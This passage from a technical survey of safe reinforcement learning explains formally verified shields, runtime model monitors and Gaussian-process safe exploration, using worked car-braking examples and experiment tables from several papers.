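A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so a designer cannot store a risk for every state. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, prove once that a rule for choosing actions is safe in all of them, and then restrict the learning agent to that rule. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The statement to prove has the form

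init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

For the car, its parts have the following meanings:

- "init" describes where the car may start, namely at any distance and speed from which it can still stop.
- "ctrl" describes which accelerations the controller may choose in each state.
- "plant" contains the equations of motion, which apply until the next decision, at most T seconds later.
- The star means that the car may go through this cycle of decision and motion any number of times.
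- The square brackets mean that "safe" must hold in every state the car can reach in this way. Here, "safe" means that the car has not touched the wall.

In words, if the car starts where it can still stop, it never hits the wall, no matter which permitted accelerations the controller chooses or how many times it chooses. The rule in "ctrl" may permit many actions in the same state, so one proof covers every policy the agent could learn that follows the rule.

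The proof needs a property that is true at the start, rules out a collision, and remains true after each cycle. For the car, the property is that the distance to the wall is greater than v²/2B, where B is the braking rate. This is the earlier definition of a recoverable state, but with a strict inequality so that the car stops before touching the wall. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

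People usually have to come up with the rule themselves. Könighofer and colleagues note that, for systems with continuous motion, finding the most permissive safe rule is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case. A designer may therefore have to accept a rule that is stricter than necessary.

### The braking guard

The rule for the car follows from ordinary mechanics. Suppose the car travels at speed v and the controller chooses an acceleration a, which is negative for braking. It cannot change its mind for T seconds. In that time the car covers

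vT + aT²/2

and its speed becomes v + aT. If it then brakes fully, it needs another (v + aT)²/2B to stop. The distance to the wall must be greater than the sum of the two. Multiplying out the square gives

(v + aT)²/2B = v²/2B + (a/B)(vT + aT²/2),

so the condition for permitting acceleration a is

distance > v²/2B + (a/B + 1)(aT²/2 + vT).

The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed. The second is the extra room the car needs if it does not brake fully for the next T seconds. With v = 20 m/s, B = 8 m/s², T = 0.1 s and no acceleration, the guard requires 25 + 2 = 27 metres. With an acceleration of 3 m/s², it requires about 27.8 metres. Under full braking, a = −B, so the second term is zero and 25 metres is enough. The guard therefore permits full braking in every recoverable state, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

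The time between decisions, T, works like the driving instructor's reaction time. With T = 0.8 seconds, the guard would require 41 metres, the same distance as the instructor. A program that checks ten times a second requires 14 metres less, which gives the agent more room.

The derivation assumes that the car is still moving at the end of the interval. If gentle braking stops it sooner, the car needs a distance of v²/2|a|, which is more than the formula gives. At a braking rate of 4 m/s² and ten decisions a second, this matters only below 0.4 m/s, but a guard described as proven has to cover that case too.

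At run time, a controller monitor applies the guard to each action the agent proposes. Fulton and Platzer add a model monitor, which checks whether the car then moved as the equations allow, because the proof applies only while the equations hold. They tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a suitable distance, and report that the agent kept the performance benefits of learning. One simple simulation is weak evidence about performance in general, but the safety guarantee comes from the proof.

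### Guarding an agent that sees only images

The braking guard needs the distance and the speed as numbers, but many agents have only a camera. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, put an object detector between the image and the guard. They trained it on many artificial images, made by combining one picture of each safety-relevant object with one background. Only the guard uses the detected positions. The agent learns from the whole image, so the detector doesn't have to recognise objects that matter only for the reward.

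If the guard rejects an action, the system picks a safe action at random. If the substitute were always the same, proposing the dangerous action would have the same result as choosing the substitute directly, so the agent would have no reason to stop proposing the dangerous one. Hunt and colleagues expect the agent to learn to avoid the dangerous action when the substitute is random, because the results are less predictable.

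The guard also has to allow for errors in the detected positions. If the detector may misplace the car and the wall by half a metre each, the guard must add a metre, which raises the 27 metres to 28. (The worked example in the paper writes the distance as the car's position minus the obstacle's. For a car that moves forward towards the obstacle, it should be the other way round.)

Hunt and colleagues make four assumptions:

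- The detector locates every safety-relevant object to within a known error, and there is a known upper limit on the number of these objects.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions it still has at least one safe action.
- The equations of motion cover everything that can really happen.
- The abstract description of the controller covers everything the agent's permitted actions can really do.

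Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, which seems too generous for the first one. A detector may stay within its error limit on thousands of test images and still miss an object in unusual light, and the guard cannot react to an obstacle the detector misses. They suggest making the detector more robust as the next step. Their system also has no model monitor, so it would not detect when the equations of motion stopped being accurate.

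They first prove that if the assumptions hold throughout a run, every state in that run is safe, including during training. Their second theorem shows that if the learning algorithm would find the best policy without the guard, it finds the best safe policy with the guard. This is because replacing unsafe actions amounts to putting the agent in a slightly different environment, where every policy behaves exactly like some safe policy in the original one. "Safe" here means permitted by the guard, so the agent can still lose reward if the guard is too strict. The second theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular algorithm would find the best policy without the guard.

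The experiments compared PPO with and without the guard in four simulated environments. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Environment | Final reward, no guard | Final reward, guard | Unsafe actions, no guard | Unsafe actions, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses and avoiding circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
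| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the last environment, an obstacle disappears when the agent hits it and leaves new messes, which the agent can collect for more reward. The guard stopped the agent from earning reward this way, which is what the environment was designed to test. But the guarded and unguarded agents both struggled to learn the last two tasks, so their similar rewards there don't show that a skilled agent would earn as much with the guard as without it. The cruise-control result is more persuasive, because the guarded agent earned almost twice as much as the unguarded one.

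The absence of violations is good evidence that the detector and the guard worked together, but weaker evidence of how they would perform on real machines, because the scenes were visually simple and the obstacles behaved as modeled.

### Generating the model from the simulator

Pranger and Könighofer say shields have remained rare in everyday reinforcement-learning research because they were hard to connect to the usual software and few researchers know how to write the models. Their toolkit from June 2026 addresses both problems. Its Python library, TempestPy, computes the risk of every action before training starts, then blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between agents and simulated environments. The user supplies a model, the condition to avoid and the threshold, and can add a shield to an existing training program in a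 few lines of code.

The second part of the toolkit, MiniGridSafe, is a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other characters that may chase the agent. It generates the shield's model automatically from the grid's definition. If the grid contains other characters, the model assumes that they always do what is worst for the agent, as in the tank.

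One test is a larger version of the cliff, with lava below and a slip probability of 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and averaged the results over five runs. Where a single slip leads into the lava, the risk is about 0.1, which is above both thresholds, so both shields kept the agent further away whenever they could. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other test, an enemy patrolled the grid and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding the enemy, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

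These tests show that the software works and that a shield with a correct model can help an agent learn. They don't test how well shields work when the model is wrong, because the toolkit generates the model and the simulated world from the same definition. Anyone who wants to use TempestPy for a different environment still has to write a model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The toolkit also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for other simulators, including one for robotics.

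## What happens when the hand-written model is wrong?

Suppose the designer of the car's braking guard assumed a braking rate of 8 m/s², but rain has reduced it to 5 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 28 metres from the wall, and the guard checks the car's actions ten times a second. At the assumed braking rate, the car would travel 2 metres if it coasted until the next check and another 25 while braking to a stop. This total of 27 metres is less than 28, so the guard permits coasting. At the next check the car is 26 metres from the wall, so the guard no longer permits coasting and the car brakes fully. On the wet road it needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 11.8 m/s.

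### A warning that comes too late

A model monitor would detect that the car's motion does not match the equations, but too late to prevent a crash. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car's speed should have fallen to 19.2 m/s, but it is still 19.5. By then the car is 24 metres from the wall and needs 38 to stop. The monitor could not have raised the alarm earlier, because a coasting car moves the same way on a wet road as on a dry one. The mismatch appears only when the car brakes, and the guard delayed braking until it was too late to stop.

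*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves what a fallback controller can repair after a monitor raises an alarm. If the controller has chosen a bad action, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the brakes or the engine, and the system stays safe. Errors in the physics are harder to handle because the monitor can detect them only after they have happened. The second theorem covers a fallback that takes over in the last state before the mismatch, and it assumes that the system follows the model from then on. On the wet road, the monitor detects the mismatch one step too late for the fallback to take over in that state, and the brakes stay weak whichever controller applies them.

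A monitor is more useful if the agent tests the doubtful assumption while it still has room to recover. If the car had braked for a tenth of a second 100 metres from the wall, the monitor would have detected the weak brakes with 98 metres left, when the car needed 38 to stop.

### Acting safely under several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a list of candidates. Each candidate has its own equations, guard and safety proof. At every step, the agent may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates. It then discards any candidate whose equations could not have produced the result.

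If the candidate braking rates for the car are 8 and 5 m/s², the stricter guard applies, and coasting at 20 m/s requires 42 metres instead of 27. On a dry road, a tenth of a second of full braking slows the car to 19.2 m/s. This rules out 5 m/s², and the requirement drops to 27 metres. On a wet road, the same test rules out 8 m/s², and the requirement stays at 42 metres.

The safety proof assumes that the true model is on the list. No observation can then contradict that model, so the agent never discards it. Because the agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, its actions are safe in reality. The proof also requires every state to offer at least one such action. This can fail when different candidates rule out different actions. For example, if a car has a wall ahead in one candidate and a lorry too close behind to stop in time in another, neither braking nor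 driving on is safe under both.

The method fails if the true model is missing from the list. With a true braking rate of 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 metres to stop. If it is 43 metres from the wall, both guards allow it to coast. It brakes at 41 metres and hits the wall at about 12.4 m/s. The first step of braking rules out both candidates, but by then a collision is unavoidable. In the published pseudocode, the list would then be empty and every action would count as safe, because the constraints come only from the remaining candidates. An implementation therefore needs a separate rule for an empty list, such as full braking, although full braking would not prevent this collision.

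Ordinary driving may leave wrong candidates on the list for a long time. An agent that earns rewards for speed has little reason to brake far from the wall, so it may keep a 42-metre limit on a dry road. A second version of the algorithm sometimes forces an action that would eliminate a candidate, but only if the action is safe under every candidate on the list. Fulton and Platzer prove that the wrong candidates eventually disappear if, in every state and for each wrong candidate, the agent has a safe action that would eliminate it.

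Fulton and Platzer describe automatic updates that change a model and its proof together, so the designer does not have to write every candidate model from scratch. One update inserts measured values for unknown quantities, another adds a noise term to the equations of motion, and a third lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A fourth builds a simple model from records of earlier runs. These updates take a lot of computation, so the designer normally applies them before the agent starts.

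The main test was a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor was constant within each episode but changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent with several candidate models never crashed and earned more reward than an agent using Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method, which crashed 204 times. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection where there was another car, then approached a crosswalk where a pedestrian might stay on the pavement or step out. The agent restored its full list of candidate models between the two parts because what it had learned about the other car didn't help it predict the pedestrian.

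These tests support the theorem, but the list included the true model in every test. The method gathers its first data safely only because someone has already thought of that model.

### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

Shields for finite models have a similar problem when a designer estimates probabilities from data. On the cliff grid, the shield permitted a step along the edge because the chance of slipping was 0.1 and the threshold was 0.15. But if the designer had estimated that chance from one slip in ten tries, the sample would be too small to show that the true probability is below 0.15.

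Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield a set of possible probabilities for each action. The shield assumes the worst of them when it calculates the lowest achievable risk from each state:

V(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) · V(s′).

This is the earlier risk calculation, except that it now uses the probabilities P from the set that give the highest risk. If the data place the chance of slipping between 0.05 and 0.35, the shield uses 0.35 and blocks the step it allowed when the estimate was 0.1.

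The intervals come from a standard statistical formula and narrow as data accumulate. If the agent slips once in ten tries, the 95% interval for the slip probability runs from about 0.003 to 0.445. If it keeps slipping at the same rate, the upper limit drops to 0.15 after a little over 200 tries. On a real cliff, the agent would fall about 20 times before the upper limit was low enough for the shield to permit the step.

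Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by assuming that data already exist, either from earlier runs or from a simulator. In their experiments, they used a simulator to sample every action in every state. The safety of the first data then depends on whoever made the earlier runs, or on the simulator being right. The intervals cover only the error from having too few samples. If the simulator represents a dry road but the real road is wet, 20,000 samples produce a very narrow interval around the wrong braking distance.

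As in Analogous Safe-state Exploration, the agent also needs a lower bound on the probability of any possible outcome, unless the designer knows which outcomes can follow each action. If that bound is 0.01 and an action leads to the same state about 370 times in a row, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that the action has no other outcome.

The shield also limits the risk of a whole run. With each action, the agent assigns a risk allowance to every state that might follow, and the probability-weighted average of these allowances must not exceed the agent's remaining allowance. In the earlier coin-toss example, with a limit of 0.5 on the risk of death, the agent can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which lets it take the fatal door only in the left room. If the agent knows only that the probability of the left room is between 0.4 and 0.6, the average could be as high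 as 0.6, so the shield rejects this assignment.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield keeps every policy within the limit and allows every policy that is safe in the worst case. Heck and colleagues had shown that a shield given only the agent's actions cannot always do both. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method, the agent must also commit to a split before the coin lands.

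The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pac-Man*. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout, and with more samples their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Shields built from simple estimates often led to high rewards but frequently missed the safety level when samples were scarce. In the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the robust method could not produce a shield from the smallest samples because no policy was safe enough in the worst case.

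Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes completes 15 episodes without a failure nearly half the time, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than these measurements.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does not use the earlier data. The agent is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It counts how often each outcome occurs as it learns its task, and every 1,000 episodes the program updates the estimated probabilities and computes a new shield.

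The shield permits an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%, assuming the worst probabilities in the estimated intervals. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. Before there are any data, almost every action looks too dangerous, so the shield mostly uses this second rule.

An overly cautious shield can block the actions that would show it is too cautious. It treats an action the agent has hardly tried the same as one the agent has found dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. Over 100 steps, the agent is almost certain to take at least one of these random actions. When the researchers restricted the random choices to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

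They tested 21 configurations and ran each 100 times. With the standard settings, the final policies performed as follows.

| Environment | Source of danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Slipping towards a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Slipping into holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | A rewarding road with a risk at every step | 5.12 | 0.0% |
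| Gravity | Drifting into a gravity well near the checkpoints | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The benefit was largest at the crossroads and near the gravity well. Without a shield, the final policies there were unsafe in 40.1% and 99.2% of episodes, respectively, although they earned rewards of 9.57 and 30.35. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities.

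The aircraft result is well above 5%, partly because the shield ignores risk that the agent has already taken. The shield's caution also had the unexpected effect of keeping the agent on an imperfect route, even if a safer one existed. The agent found this route early and collected a lot of data on it, which narrowed the intervals along it and made less familiar routes look more dangerous by comparison.

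The results depended heavily on the shield's settings. At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, but one that looked 100 steps ahead did not. Near the gravity well, updating the shield every 250 episodes resulted in no unsafe episodes but a reward of −2.32. Updating it every 2,000 episodes raised the reward to 12.92, but 8.2% of episodes were unsafe. No single interval was best in all five environments.

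Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations during training may be unavoidable. Their method suits a system that can survive them, such as a robot that can slip and get up. It isn't safe enough for a car heading towards a wall, because violations can happen while it gathers its first data.

### Starting from a cautious limit

An agent can collect its first data safely if the designer knows limits, however loose, that certainly hold for the unknown quantities in the model. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a guard safe for any valid limits on these quantities. The agent starts with cautious limits and tightens them as it takes measurements, and the same proof still applies.

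Suppose the designer knows only that the car brakes at 3 m/s² or more. The guard then requires about 69 metres for coasting at 20 m/s. The agent can measure its braking, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². To keep the chance of overestimating the braking below one in ten million, the agent has to subtract 5.2 standard deviations from the result. If a single measurement gives 5 m/s², the lower limit is 2.4 m/s², which is below the 3 m/s² the designer already knew. If 100 measurements average 5 m/s², the noise in the average is ten times smaller and the limit rises to 4.74 m/s². The guard now requires about 44 metres, close to the 42 it would require if the braking were known to be exactly 5 m/s².

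Every such calculation uses part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer will tolerate. When the budget runs out, the agent keeps its current limits. The agent may choose which measurements to average and how much of the budget to use, but only without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could pick the most favorable readings and overestimate the strength of its brakes. For the same reason, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later decision.

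The unknown can also vary from place to place. In one example, a train runs on tracks of unknown slope, and the designer knows a Lipschitz constant for the slope's effect on the train's acceleration. A measurement at one point therefore bounds the effect at nearby points, and the bound loosens with distance. Averaging many measurements can help when they are noisy and the slope changes slowly, but averaging only a few can be better when the slope changes quickly. The agent learned how many to average and performed about as well as the best fixed rule.

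Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with a shield that kept its initial limits and with an agent that had no shield. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, slope changes quickly relative to noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
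| Train on varied tracks, slope changes slowly relative to noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, and the adaptive one recovered most of the return lost with the fixed one. In the bridge task, the robot could not cross the river until it knew where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it found the bridge, but with the fixed shield it never learned to cross.

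This method answers the problem of the first data more convincingly than the others here. It allows for a continuous range of possibilities and noisy measurements, and the agent never has to act outside the guard. It also requires expert work. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

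The first braking limit still has to be true. If the brakes manage only 2 m/s² on ice, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a guard that requires 69 lets it get too close. A designer can allow for this by starting with a limit of 1 m/s², but the car would then need 202 metres ahead of it to be allowed to coast at 20 m/s.

### When the sensors or the model leave something out

In the examples so far, the agent knew where it was and how fast it was going. Mitsch and Platzer extend model monitors to systems where sensors are inaccurate and the agent cannot measure everything that matters. Their monitors check whether some combination of true values, within the stated error bounds, could have produced the readings.

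Allowing for such errors makes a monitor slower to react. Suppose each speed reading is accurate to within ±0.2 m/s. A tenth of a second of full braking on a dry road reduces the speed by 0.8 m/s, so the measured drop may be anything from 0.4 to 1.2 m/s. On the wet road the true drop is 0.5 m/s, so the monitor may not detect the mismatch. After three tenths of a second, the measured drop should be at least 2.0 m/s on a dry road but can be at most 1.9 m/s on the wet one, so the monitor is certain to detect the mismatch, but by then the car has travelled almost 6 metres.

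A command can also fail to have its intended effect, for instance when wheels slip. The designer can state in advance that actual braking may differ from commanded braking by up to 3 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² then agrees with the model and raises no alarm, but the safety proof has to cover it, so the guard requires 42 metres on every road.

Some errors never trigger a monitor. Suppose the guard's model of the brakes is exact, but the guard relies on an object detector like the one Hunt and colleagues used. With a metre of allowance for errors in position, the guard lets the car coast only if the measured distance to the wall is at least 28 metres. In heavy rain, the detector places the wall 3 metres too far away. When the car is 25.5 metres from the wall, the detector reports 28.5, and the guard lets the car coast for another 2 metres. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at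 about 4.9 m/s. The monitor does not trigger because the detector makes the same error every time, so the measured distance shrinks exactly as the model predicts. A second sensor that measures distance in a different way could reveal the error.

Hidden changes in the environment can also cause problems. Suppose the car tests its brakes on a dry stretch of road and discards the candidate with a braking rate of 5 m/s². If the last 50 metres before the wall are wet, the car is back in the situation at the start of this section, with a guard that requires only 27 metres. The state contains distance and speed but not the grip of the road, so the car can brake differently in two states that look identical to the agent. Neither candidate was the true model, because each assumed the same grip everywhere. The agent could restore the discarded candidate whenever the surface might have changed, as it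 did between the intersection and the crosswalk, but someone has to tell it when to do so. A model that allows any braking rate between 5 and 8 m/s² at any moment would also be safe, but braking tests could never refute it, so the car would always have to keep 42 metres.

Objects missing from the model are harder still to handle. A shield can allow for a pedestrian who might step into the road only if the model includes that pedestrian. If the detector misses someone behind a parked van, the shield has no distance to check. The car moves exactly as its equations predict until it hits the person, so a monitor that compares its motion with those equations would not raise an alarm in time. The designer could assume that someone may be behind every van, but the car would then have to pass each one slowly enough to stop.

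## How do Gaussian-process methods enlarge a small safe region?

A designer who cannot reliably model the danger may still know a few safe situations, such as a car at walking pace far from the wall. Gaussian-process methods use these situations as an initial safe set. The agent takks measurements inside the set, works out which neighbouring states must also be safe, and measures those next, so the set grows.

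Gaussian-process methods require a safety function, a number that the agent can measure and that must not fall below a threshold. Suppose a car always starts braking 40 metres from a wall, and the safety function is the distance left when it stops, which must be at least 5 metres. The agent chooses the speed v at which the car starts braking. With braking of 8 m/s², the distance left is 40 − v²/16. The agent does not know this formula, only that 10 m/s is safe.

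### Estimates with an error margin

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ at every point. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly a measurement at one point informs the estimate at another. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²),

where s is the uncertainty before any measurements and ℓ, the lengthscale, determines how quickly the influence of a measurement fades with distance. If the estimate starts at zero everywhere, a single exact measurement y at the point x₀ changes it to

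μ(x) = ρy, with uncertainty σ(x) = s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ = k(x, x₀)/s².

At x₀, ρ is 1, so the estimate equals the measurement and the uncertainty is zero. Far from x₀, ρ is close to 0, and the measurement barely changes the estimate or its uncertainty. With several measurements, the same calculation uses matrices. If the measurements are noisy, some uncertainty remains even at the measured points.

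For the car, let s be 20 metres and ℓ be 10 m/s. The car tries 10 m/s and stops with 33.75 metres to spare. For 16 m/s, ρ is 0.835, so the estimate μ is 28.2 metres and the uncertainty σ is 11.0 metres. The agent treats μ − βσ as the worst plausible value. With β = 2, this lower bound is 6.2 metres at 16 m/s, which is above the threshold, so the agent may try that speed. It may not try 17 m/s, where the bound is 1.5 metres and falls below the threshold.

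At 16 m/s, the car stops with 24 metres to spare. The two measurements together raise the lower bound at 20 m/s from −11 metres to just over 5, so the agent tries that speed, and the car stops with 15 metres to spare. After this third measurement, the lower bound is 5.6 metres at 23 m/s and 2.0 metres at 24 m/s. The agent may try 23 m/s, where the car would actually have 6.9 metres left, but not 24 m/s, where it would have only 4.

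The agent is right each time because the true values lie within its bounds. In the theory, β comes from a formula whose main input is a limit on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the chosen kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm called SafeOpt on these bounds in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It looks for the best setting of a system, such as the strength of a controller's corrections, and tries one setting per round. In the original version, the same unknown function measures both performance and safety. Each round has five steps:

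1. Update the Gaussian process with all the measurements so far, and compute a lower and an upper bound for every setting.
2. Add a setting to the safe set if the lower bound at some setting already in the set, minus the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two, is at or above the threshold.
3. Find the expanders. These are safe settings where a measurement as high as the upper bound would add at least one new setting to the safe set.
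4. Find the possible optima. These are safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
5. Among the expanders and possible optima, try the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

An agent that looked only for the optimum could settle on the best setting in a safe set that was still small. Looking only for expanders would keep it measuring the edges of the set, even where performance was poor.

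If the Lipschitz constant in step 2 is 4, meaning the car loses at most 4 metres for each extra m/s, the first measurement shows that every speed up to about 17.2 m/s is safe. In practice, researchers often skip this step and compare the Gaussian process's lower bound at each setting with the threshold, as in the car example.

With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, and it finds a setting whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best it can reach by expanding the initial safe set. Researchers have used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor drone.

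### What a moving agent adds

SafeOpt can try any setting in its safe set, whatever it tried before. A rover cannot jump to a distant patch of ground in the same way. It has to drive there, and it must not end up somewhere it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* adapts SafeOpt to this problem with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent knows where each action leads but not how safe the states are. It may visit a new state only if the state meets three conditions:

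- **Safe.** The lower bound at some state already in the safe set, minus the Lipschitz constant times the distance, is at or above the threshold.
- **Reachable.** One action leads there from a state already in the safe set.
- **Returnable.** Some path leads back to the earlier safe set and passes only through states that meet the safety condition.

The agent picks the expander with the greatest uncertainty, travels to it by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the safe set. It stops when the uncertainty at every expander is below a chosen tolerance. The initial safe set can be a single state if the agent can stay there.

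Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. They also prove that after finitely many measurements the agent has found every state that any algorithm could safely reach with equally accurate measurements. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the reachable area and with how quickly safety can change from one state to the next.

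The SafeMDP experiment used a height map of Mars covering 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold was 25 degrees to leave a margin. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since a slope too steep to climb may be safe to descend. The rover started on fairly flat ground between a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. Each version of the algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

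| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety condition | Crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| No search for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after exploring for a while |

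The version without a safety condition still required the rover to have a way back. This did not help, because its transition model treated Mars as flat and wrongly predicted that the rover could drive back from anywhere.

The experiment clearly shows that the agent needs both conditions, but it covers only one patch of ground. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration, and used a fixed error margin that was less cautious than the theorem requires. The results therefore show that the method can work with looser settings, but they don't show that the theorem's guarantee still holds.

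### Learning the dynamics as well

SafeMDP relies on knowing where each action leads. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) drop this requirement in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They use a Gaussian process to learn how the system moves, and they enlarge a region of attraction, the set of states from which a policy brings the system back to a chosen resting point.

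They use a Lyapunov function V to show that a region has this property. V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V decreases at every step from a state in the region V ≤ c, the system can never leave that region. Because the agent is unsure of the dynamics, V must decrease for every next state that is plausible under the Gaussian process.

Suppose the state is a single number x, the resting point is 0, and V = x². The estimated next state is 0.8x, with an error of up to 0.05x². The worst plausible next state has size 0.8|x| + 0.05x², which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is below 4. The agent can safely collect data inside that region. If the data reduce the possible error to 0.025x², the region grows to all states with |x| below 8.

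The agent can also improve its policy so that the region grows further. Computers cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid and use Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. The grid limits the method to systems with few variables. With a thousand grid values for each variable, two variables require a million checks and four require a trillion. Their experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two variables, angle and angular speed. The algorithm improved a neural-network policy without the pendulum falling over.

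In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) also let the agent learn its dynamics, in a single run without resets. The method still relies on an initial safe set and a policy that keeps the system inside it. Every plan must obey the constraints and end in the safe set under all plausible dynamics. It must also, under at least one of them, pass through a state where the model is very uncertain.

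The agent may not reach that state, because it does not know exactly how it will move, but it learns something either way. If it moves as planned, it takes a measurement where the model is uncertain. If it strays far from the plan, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there.

The SageDynX algorithm explores only as much as the task requires. It compares the highest reward that is plausible under the current model with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. It always keeps a safe way back to the safe set but rarely has to use it. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, its total shortfall relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two other methods. One of these never updated its model, and the other explored for a fixed period before starting the task.

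Prajapat and colleagues also prove how many measurements any such algorithm needs in the worst case. For a Matérn kernel, the kind Turchetta and colleagues used for the Mars terrain, the number is at least of the order of

(σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(n/ν),

where σ is the noise, ε is the tolerance, B is the limit on the RKHS norm, n is the number of state variables, and ν describes how smooth the function is. With six variables, as in the drone task, and the Mars kernel's ν of 5/2, halving the tolerance multiplies this number by about 21. A better algorithm cannot avoid this cost without further assumptions.

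### Replacing the safe set with a safe policy

Vignola and colleagues use the kind of starting policy described earlier, one that is safe under all plausible dynamics, instead of an initial safe set. Their limit is also soft, applying to the expected cost of an episode.

Checking a policy against infinitely many possible dynamics is usually impractical, so the algorithm draws a finite number of random samples from the Gaussian process. A policy is acceptable if its cost is at least a small margin below the budget under every sample. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the margin covers the remaining difference.

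For a 5% chance of error, the proof requires at least about 3·exp(nB²/2) samples, where n is the number of state variables and B again limits the RKHS norm. With four variables, this is about 9,000 samples if B is 2 and about 200 million if B is 3. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those cases.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the algorithm stayed within its limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks, which is good evidence that the samples matter. On a real remote-controlled race car, the algorithm improved on the starting policy and stayed within a limit on the energy lost in collisions with tyres. This test used three random seeds and replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks.

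### Random movement

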